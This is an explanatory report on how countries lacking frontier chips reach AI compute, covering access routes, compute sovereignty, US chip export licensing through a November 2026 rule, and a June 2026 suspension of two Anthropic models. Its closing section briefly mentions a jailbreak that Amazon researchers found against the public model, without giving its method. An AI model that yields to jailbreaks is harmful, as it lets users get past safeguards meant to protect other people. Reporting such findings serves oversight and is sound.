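# How countries without frontier chips or large data centers get access to AI computing power

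## What computing power countries lack and how they can reach it

Artificial intelligence requires a great deal of computing power, or compute, and the United States and China have most of the world's supply. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts their combined share at 90 percent. Poor countries have almost none. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's co-location capacity (space in data centers that companies rent for their own servers) in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent.

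Governments, hospitals, banks and universities outside the two leading countries also use AI. They pay for models that run abroad, rent capacity from foreign cloud companies, persuade those companies to build locally, buy chips under license, or download published models. These routes differ in price, quality, and who can raise the price, read the data or switch the system off.

### Chips, data centers and the work they do

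An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images on screens, a task that uses much the same arithmetic. A large model needs hundreds or thousands of these chips working together, so operators install them in data centers, which are buildings with the power, cooling and fast internal networks to run them as one system.

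AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by running large amounts of text or images through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model, to improve its output. Training a large model occupies a big cluster of the best chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Older chips can often handle a single request, but a service with millions of users needs many chips. Fine-tuning is a smaller round of training that adapts an existing model, for example by using documents in a local language. A hospital that wants help reading scans needs inference, and only a country that intends to build its own large model needs large-scale training capacity.

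Very few companies can make the chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) describes a supply chain in which the American company Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. A newcomer would have to match the skills of all three, and the factories alone cost tens of billions of dollars. China has been trying for years, but the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A few buyers also own most of the finished chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

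Cheap electricity is only a limited help to countries that lack computing power. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, modeled the trade in compute among 85 countries. Production costs differed by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Buyers' trust, stable rules and access to finance mattered more.

### Five ways in

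API access gives a country the least control. An API (application programming interface) lets the user's software send requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's machines and receive the answers. The user needs no AI chips and can use the newest models on the day they are released. But the provider sets the price, chooses which versions stay available, handles the data that users send, and can close an account.

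Renting cloud capacity gives a customer the use of a machine for hours or months and control over what runs on it. The seller is often a hyperscaler, one of the handful of companies that run cloud data centers worldwide. Capacity is easy to rent across borders, so a laboratory in Nairobi can use chips in Frankfurt, though with some delay and with its data sent abroad. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 percent of global cloud exports.

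A government can also bring a foreign company's data center into the country. This shortens network delay, keeps data inside the border and puts the building under local law, but the foreign company still runs the machines. Vendors now sell packages for customers who worry about depending on a foreign company. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* covers those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and concludes that they add some domestic control but often change the form of the dependence without reducing it.

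A state, university or local firm that owns a cluster buys the chips and decides who uses them. Governments have run scientific supercomputers since the 1960s, although most were not meant for AI. The owner still needs a seller and, for advanced American chips, often a US export license, under rules that Washington has rewritten more than once since 2025. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. In CNAS's view, a national data center shifts a country's exposure from American cloud companies to American chip companies.

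Open-weight models give users control over the model as well as the machine. Anyone can download the published weights and run them on a rented server, a national cluster, or a desktop computer with one good graphics card, and nobody can take the downloaded copy back. But a large model will not fit on a small or old chip, and such chips are all that many researchers have. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* mentions Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the University of Córdoba in Argentina, who works with outdated chips in a converted classroom.

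Most countries use several of these routes at once, and a national project may well consist of an open-weight model on rented foreign machines.

### Whose territory, whose company, whose chips

Politicians often call the goal "compute sovereignty", a loose term. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a "sovereign" capability can mean one located in the country, or one that is also locally owned. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides the idea into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip vendors.

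Researchers counted the cloud regions that offer AI chips. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centers in one area, and customers who rent computing have to pick one. The researchers used the public listings of nine companies with about 70 percent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the smaller European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, spread over 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the chips were good enough for training, while the other nine had chips suited only to inference. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

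American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. The United States had only 26 AI regions, so American companies ran at least 61 in other countries. Only the United States, China and a few European states had AI regions at home that their own companies ran. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford data, shows domestic suppliers of accelerators only in the United States and China, and attributes more than 95 percent of the world's accelerators to American chipmakers.

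The census records which types of chip a region offers but not how many, so a region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep the quantities secret. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed for the first round, in 2023, thought that some regions had very few chips, enough for only a limited number of customers, and that American regions probably had the most. Chips are therefore likely to be distributed more unevenly than regions are. The census also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and small local clouds, which may matter a good deal in their home markets.

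Newer figures exist, but none updates the count of 33 countries. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has automated the method and now counts availability zones, the smaller units within a region, so its numbers are not comparable with those of 2025. Its count also omits Huawei for now. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that six large providers increased their number of cloud regions by 7 percent in 2025, almost double the pace of the year before, with two new regions each in Mexico and Indonesia. That figure includes cloud regions without AI chips.

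South Africa is a useful example because its results differ so much from level to level. It does well on territory. The first census, in 2023, found three cloud regions there, and one of them had AI-relevant GPUs, Nvidia V100s, which are a 2017 design. iAfrica reported that by 2025 the country had four AI regions, as many as South Korea or Australia, with two fit for training and two for inference. These counts depend somewhat on which chips the researchers look for. AWS (2020), Amazon's cloud business, had announced Nvidia T4 chips in its Cape Town region, but the 2023 census did not track that model. The OECD rates the T4 as capable of inference only.

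No South African company appears in the census. MyBroadband's *Cloud explosion in South Africa* names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei as having cloud regions in the country, and according to iAfrica, foreign companies own all four of the AI regions. Three of the four named companies are based in the United States and one in China, which provides at least some diversification. The chips, Nvidia's V100 and T4, are also foreign, and South Africa has no accelerator maker that could supply substitutes.

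Whether this is a problem depends on the user. Hawkins and colleagues say that the relevant level varies with a government's aims. For a Cape Town hospital that wants quick answers and patient records kept in the country, data centers in South Africa can be enough. A ministry that fears a foreign order to cut off service also has to consider who operates the data centers and where the chips come from.

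### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

The census covers nine companies. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched more widely. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They used the same question for every country, and when the answer was unclear, they searched Google and trade databases. They recorded 26 variables for each project and reviewed the entries by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, none of them in the United States, with a combined value of $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied hardware or money.

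American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but accounted for 48 percent of their value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the figures were 27 and 56 percent. Chinese companies had 8 percent of projects and 5 percent of value, most of it inside China. Domestic operators elsewhere had 11 percent of value. The paper puts foreign companies' share of the value at roughly 53 percent, which seems to include Chinese companies' projects in China. Without those, the paper's breakdown gives about 49 percent.

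No operator is known for 53 percent of the projects in the sample, which make up 36 percent of its value. Many of these were still plans, which often have no announced operator. The American share rises to about 75 percent if we count only the value with a known operator. South Africa, like India, Taiwan and South Korea, has over $10 billion in projects and no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some of that money may belong to local firms that the Oxford census could not capture, and some to foreign firms not yet named.

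The data use investment value as a proxy for compute because hardly any project publishes its chip count. It is a reasonable rough guide to size, and Lokshin's finding that hardware sells at a world price makes a dollar in one country fairly comparable with a dollar in another. It is much weaker for comparing a project that buys AI chips with one that buys ordinary storage, or a long-term plan with a finished building. Big buyers also get discounts, which makes dollar amounts less comparable. Announced money does not always become installed hardware, and 12 percent of the projects had reported delays, cancellations or similar trouble. The wording of the search question probably tilted the sample toward projects that somebody had already described as national, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024. According to CNAS, governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first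 quarter of 2026 alone than in all of 2024.

### How foreign law reaches a local data center

An American operator can bring a data center abroad under American law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its soil, or conduct elsewhere that substantially affects its territory. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A data center in Johannesburg with an American operator therefore falls under South African law because of its location and American law because of its operator.

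The standard example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows American authorities, with a warrant or similar legal order, to make companies under US jurisdiction hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay, reports that in June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary confirmed under oath before the French Senate that it could not guarantee to keep data in France out of the reach of US authorities. China has laws with a similar reach over its own companies. The CLOUD Act covers only data, so a government that wanted to stop a foreign data center from computing would need another power, such as sanctions or export controls.

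Richardson and colleagues use their figures to estimate that American legal claims cover 76 percent of world capacity. About 54 percent of the total is on US soil, and American companies operate some 48 percent of the rest by value. The estimate has the same weaknesses as the value figures. Gaps in the Chinese data probably make it too high, and the unnamed operators may make it too low. A legal claim also gives a state control only if the company cooperates, the state can enforce its order and the host country does not successfully resist.

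*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect where everyone else already has. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. The US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records after the attacks of 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Cloud computing fits the pattern well, since the CLOUD Act works like the panopticon effect and refusing a chip license works like the chokepoint effect.

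A government's power over a hub is limited in two ways. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, attributes much of the power to the technology firms themselves and describes governments as trying to contain it, and a firm with customers in a hundred countries has its own reasons to resist its home government. Power over a hub also weakens with use, because every cutoff gives other countries a reason to build alternatives, though for chips that takes many years.

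### Dependence, leverage and oversight

This report compares dependence across cases using three measures: what would stop working if a supplier or its government withdrew, how soon it would stop, and what could replace it. Every country depends on others to some extent. Brookings (2026) finds choke points at each layer of AI, from minerals to models, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping dependencies layer by layer and then spreading them over more suppliers and partners. The five routes to computing power carry quite different risks, and the times given here are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

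| Route | What stops | How soon | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Every service built on the model | Minutes | Another provider's model, or an open-weight one |
| Rented cloud | All work on the rented machines | Minutes to weeks | Another cloud company, if the customer has kept copies of its data |
| Foreign-run data center at home | The operator's software, staff and support | Days to months | A new operator, if the law and the equipment allow one |
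| Owned cluster | Repairs, updates and new chips | Months to years | Spare parts, or another maker's chips |
| Open weights | Future versions of the model | Never, for copies already downloaded | Another developer's model |

Withdrawing access is the most extreme way to use a country's dependence on foreign computing power. A supplier can also use that dependence to raise prices, and a foreign government can use it to press for favors.

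A country has leverage over its suppliers when it can offer or withhold something they value, such as customers, capital, land with a power connection, minerals or diplomatic support. This leverage may come from the country's companies or from what is on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control. South Africa mines platinum-group metals that chipmakers need, and Tech Policy Press' *South Africa Has AI Leverage* criticizes the government for seeking nothing in return for them in its draft AI policy. Minerals help a government negotiate only if it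 can restrict the supply and buyers cannot easily go elsewhere.

Oversight is the ability to test, log, inspect and stop an AI system in use. It depends on the level of access, which ranges from questioning a finished model to examining its weights and the machine it runs on. A government whose agencies use a foreign API can test the answers, log its own requests and stop sending them. It can do more if a data center is on its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe proposals for legal checks when data and algorithms arrive at the site, which would require the operator to keep records and turn away systems that break the rules. These powers are imprecise, though. A South African inspector with a court order could close a data center in Cape Town, but that would also cut off every other customer in the building.

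## US chip licensing by country, from the 2025 tiers to the November 2026 rule

The United States can decide which countries get advanced AI chips even when neither the seller nor the buyer is American. National clusters and foreign companies' data centers both depend directly on that decision because they need the chips on site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, determines which chips need an export license, for which countries and for which uses. It first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions to more than 40 other countries a year later. In January 2025 it published a worldwide system that would have capped what most of the world could buy. BIS never enforced that system, and in November 2026 it repealed most of it and adopted the rule now in force.

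### How a US rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that people still use as a unit for counting AI compute, in Taiwan. The chip can go to a server assembler and then to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still covers it because of the foreign direct product rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product.

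TSMC's chips easily meet this condition. Designers lay out the circuits with software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC coats and etches its wafers on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and other American companies, and it has no practical substitute for those machines. The rule also depends on a chip's destination. BIS at first applied it only to AI chips bound for certain countries, and the January 2025 system extended it to the whole world. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide reach.

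A chip can fall under the regulations without needing a license. A German university, for example, can buy H100s without one. But the chip stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, so BIS can add a country or a use to its list without foreign approval. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. A Malaysian company that sells its servers to another company in the same town may therefore need a US license.

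American officials have no police powers in Malaysia, and their leverage over foreign firms comes mostly from being able to restrict those firms' access to American goods. BIS can put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to sell it those goods and often cannot get one. Few chip companies could do without American goods for long.

### What a license application involves

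The seller usually applies, and the buyer's government has no formal role. For a reexport, the foreign company that ships the chips can file. The applicant classifies the item, checks the destination, customer and intended use against the rules, and submits an electronic form through BIS's SNAP-R system. The form lists the purchaser, any intermediaries and the final user, and describes what the chips are for. BIS shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order sets a target of 90 days for a decision, but the count pauses when officials send questions back to the applicant. An approval can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale or regular reports on where the chips are.

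The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy, which sets how officials must approach that type of application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. Case-by-case review leaves officials the most discretion and gives applicants the least certainty.

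A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China shows how much officials can ask for, though its conditions are stricter than most countries would face. The applicant must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The recipient must screen its own customers so that parties under US restrictions cannot use the chips over the internet. The seller can supply the shipping figures from its own records, but it has to rely on the recipient for the screening.

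Data centers can avoid applying for a license for every shipment through the validated end user program, which BIS opened to them in October 2024. A data center submits once to checks of its physical and computer security and can then receive chips under a general authorization. The program suits large operators with security staff and lawyers better than it suits universities.

### Counting chips in TPP

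US rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chipmaker from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

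Under the thresholds BIS set in 2023, the most tightly controlled class includes data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some smaller chips with high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The V100, the older Nvidia chip in South Africa's cloud regions, has a TPP of about 2,000 and is outside the class, so a country can fill a data center with V100s without this kind of license.

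TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a good deal for inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of only about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100, which made it quite good at inference. BIS imposed a license requirement on it in April 2025 despite its low TPP. A TPP limit is thus a reasonable measure of a country's capacity to train models but a weaker measure of its capacity to run them.

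### The three tiers of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country but relaxed the requirement for some. It was meant to keep the most capable AI away from hostile states while giving other countries access if they accepted security conditions.

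Commentators described the result as three tiers of countries. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany, whose companies could buy chips without a cap. The middle tier contained more than 100 countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Singapore, India, Brazil and Kenya. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and officials would normally refuse licenses for countries in this tier.

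Each middle-tier country had a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, or about 22,000 B200s. Officials would presume approval until a country's licensed imports reached the cap, then refuse further applications. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap.

The limit of 50,000 H100s was far more than most of these countries had or could afford, but it was tight for governments that wanted to host the largest projects. In 2024 the American company xAI built a single cluster in Memphis with 100,000 chips, twice what the rule allowed a whole country over three years.

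The rule also let buyers get chips outside the cap:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without an individual license. This would have covered nearly every university and hospital.
- **Approved global operators.** A company headquartered in a top-tier country could win one approval for data centers around the world. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
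- **Approved national operators.** A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a separate allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.

Approved operators had to meet security standards. The terms favored foreign hyperscalers over local firms. Microsoft could add capacity in Poland without using up Poland's cap, while a Polish cloud company's chips would count against it unless the company had special approval.

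BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists this among the main changes and specifies that the control covered closed weights, which the developer keeps private. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and open-weight models were exempt. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its top speed would reach that threshold in about two months, so a middle-tier country that put its whole cap into one project could in principle have trained such a model itself. Storing a foreign company's weights on a local server would have required a license or an exception, but API users would not have been affected.

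### Why BIS never enforced the tiers

The Biden administration had two reasons for the tiers. First, smugglers were moving chips to China through third countries, and controls on China alone could do little to stop chips that were first exported legally to another country. Second, companies were planning very large data centers in places with cheap power and available capital, notably the Gulf, while the administration wanted most frontier training to stay in the United States and allied countries. The caps also gave the administration something to offer in exchange for better security.

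Many of the objections came from friendly governments. Only 10 of the 27 EU members were in the top tier, although the EU is a single market and a company can move servers from Germany to Poland without customs checks. The European Commission protested the day the rule appeared, arguing that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Switzerland, Singapore and Israel, all close US partners, were in the same tier as countries with far weaker ties to the United States.

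American industry was just as critical. Nvidia complained that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. Governments might want to switch, but they could not do so soon, because Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's and customers in China take most of it. Smith's argument is stronger over ten years than over three, since a cap gives every government a reason to help a second supplier grow.

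On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the tiers would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It also promised a replacement, which came 18 months later. The old text stayed in the regulations in the meantime, and according to Morrison Foerster it was unclear whether some parts still applied, because the rule had also codified earlier guidance. During this period the US government dealt with individual governments, most visibly that of the United Arab Emirates.

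### Country licenses since November 19, 2026

The replacement is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. BIS released it on November 16, and it came into force on November 19. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules had "AI", because of an executive order on terminology. It formally removes the tiers, the national caps and the control on model weights. Washington is still interested in controlling models, however, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign access to two of Anthropic's.

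Sellers now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means passing controlled chips, or the use of them, to someone who isn't allowed to have them. There is no national cap on chip shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

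The rule also brings back license requirements for three older country groups, according to Morrison Foerster. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. Kazakhstan is in D:1, and Saudi Arabia is in D:4. The 2025 rule had replaced these lists with a worldwide requirement, so repealing it without restoring them would have left a gap.

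| Where the buyer is | January 2025 rule (never enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan, South Korea | No cap | No license |
| India, Kenya, Poland, South Africa | License, with a national cap | No license |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | License, with a national cap | License, unless the buyer or its parent is headquartered in the US |
| Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia | License, with a national cap | License |
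| China, Russia | License, normally refused | License |

The table covers ordinary purchases. A company headquartered in China still needs a license for these chips in any country, and the control on data centers described below also applies everywhere.

Most countries in the old middle tier are better off under this system than they would have been under the caps. Poland and India can import as many H100s as they can pay for. But exports to Malaysia and Singapore now require a license, while exports to comparable neighbors such as the Philippines do not.

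The exclusion for American buyers makes the rule's effect uneven across the five countries. A company headquartered in the United States, or with a parent there, can receive chips in Malaysia without a license. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), it must file a monthly report to qualify. A Malaysian firm that wants the same chips must wait for a licensing decision from Washington. The exclusion may make sense as a security measure, since BIS can question an American company much more easily than a foreign one. But it favors American-owned data centers in the host country and makes domestic ownership slower and less certain. Priority reviews for approved American export packages could have the same effect.

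Countries that want to design their own chips also face a stricter test. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule narrows the ways of showing that a chip is not controlled, depending on where the designer or its parent company is. A start-up in an affected country may find it harder to persuade TSMC to make its chip, even if the chip is for cars.

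### The worldwide control on data centers with Chinese customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent remote access to one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. Because the chips themselves did not move, renting them out did not legally count as exporting them. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014.

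The new control works around that opinion by regulating chip shipments. A seller needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows that the data center will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or have a parent there. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who the customers are. BIS reviews these license applications case by case.

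Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. The limit for B200s is about 333 chips, or some 42 eight-chip servers. BIS controls computing power on this scale because it can train or run advanced models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 760 H100s could do the same work in roughly five months. Such a cluster is far smaller than the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that leading laboratories use in 2026, but it is enough to make a useful model or serve one to many people.

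The limit applies to a single data center or to linked data centers, which are sites on a common network that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer between linked sites. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is allowed, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 12.6 million and the operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

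The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Brazil buys chips for local banks and two years later signs up a large Chinese customer, it needs a license at that point, although no chip has moved. This holds even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original import. Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not avoid the control either, because the usual exemption from US export law for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply here.

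Operators that served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The wording reflects how little Washington can do about chips already installed. US officials cannot switch them off, but they can block new orders, replacement parts and the next generation of chips. This is a serious threat to a data center that plans to stay competitive, but less so to an operator that already has all the hardware it wants for the next few years.

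BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what a customer sees next, because it does not regard them as the same kind of threat. This exception may be hard to enforce because the same GPUs can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within hours. An operator that relies on the exception needs some way of knowing what its tenants run, but cloud companies normally promise not to inspect their customers' workloads.

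### The security case and the objections to it

BIS argues that powerful AI models could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. A Chinese military contractor could run the same calculations on a rented cluster as on one it owned, so it makes little sense to bar the contractor from buying a cluster but let it rent one in a neighboring country. The announcement by BIS (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

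A customer who rents chips can lose access in minutes, but a chip in a warehouse in Shenzhen cannot be recovered. This supports licensing and monitoring rentals, which the rule allows, more than leaving them unregulated. It also suggests that BIS should treat chip smuggling as a worse problem than chip rental.

A scandal at Nvidia partly explains the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair over which Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Huang had admitted a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*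 (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the Commerce Department was under pressure over claims that it had ignored smuggling. President Trump was also on his way to meet Xi Jinping. These circumstances may explain why the government acted without consulting anyone first, though they don't make the security argument wrong.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule it published. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen that happen before. This matters to other governments because the technical staff at BIS, whom foreign officials and companies know, may have less say in how the rule develops.

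The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for public comment, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027. The firm also calls "contestable" the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to dispute any suggestion that it had broken the law. Operators must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, which is costly for a small operator and hard for any operator when ownership runs through several layers of companies.

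The affected governments complain instead that Washington expects them to help enforce a rule they did not make. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia has responded most publicly. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from other countries. Malaysian companies need clearer guidance on the license requirements, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

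The rule had not changed by December 3, 2026, when *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) described it as BIS had announced it in November. On December 1, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials could not enforce it because they lacked proper records of who in Malaysia was buying the chips. He had asked Washington for the buyers' names (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, The News International, 2026).

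## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models

Chip licensing only indirectly affects people who use AI through an API. Until June 2026, American companies assumed they could sell API access abroad without an export license. On June 12, the Commerce Department required a license for two new models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide for almost three weeks.

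### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer blocks, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defense program, could use it. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that Anthropic had given Mythos to organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

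Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic now needed a license to give either model to any foreigner anywhere, or it would face criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

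Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows at best where someone is, and the order covered a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. The company therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

American organizations got access back first. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models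 on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. As of June 30 Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 again.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The dispute was about a jailbreak for Fable 5 found by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics.

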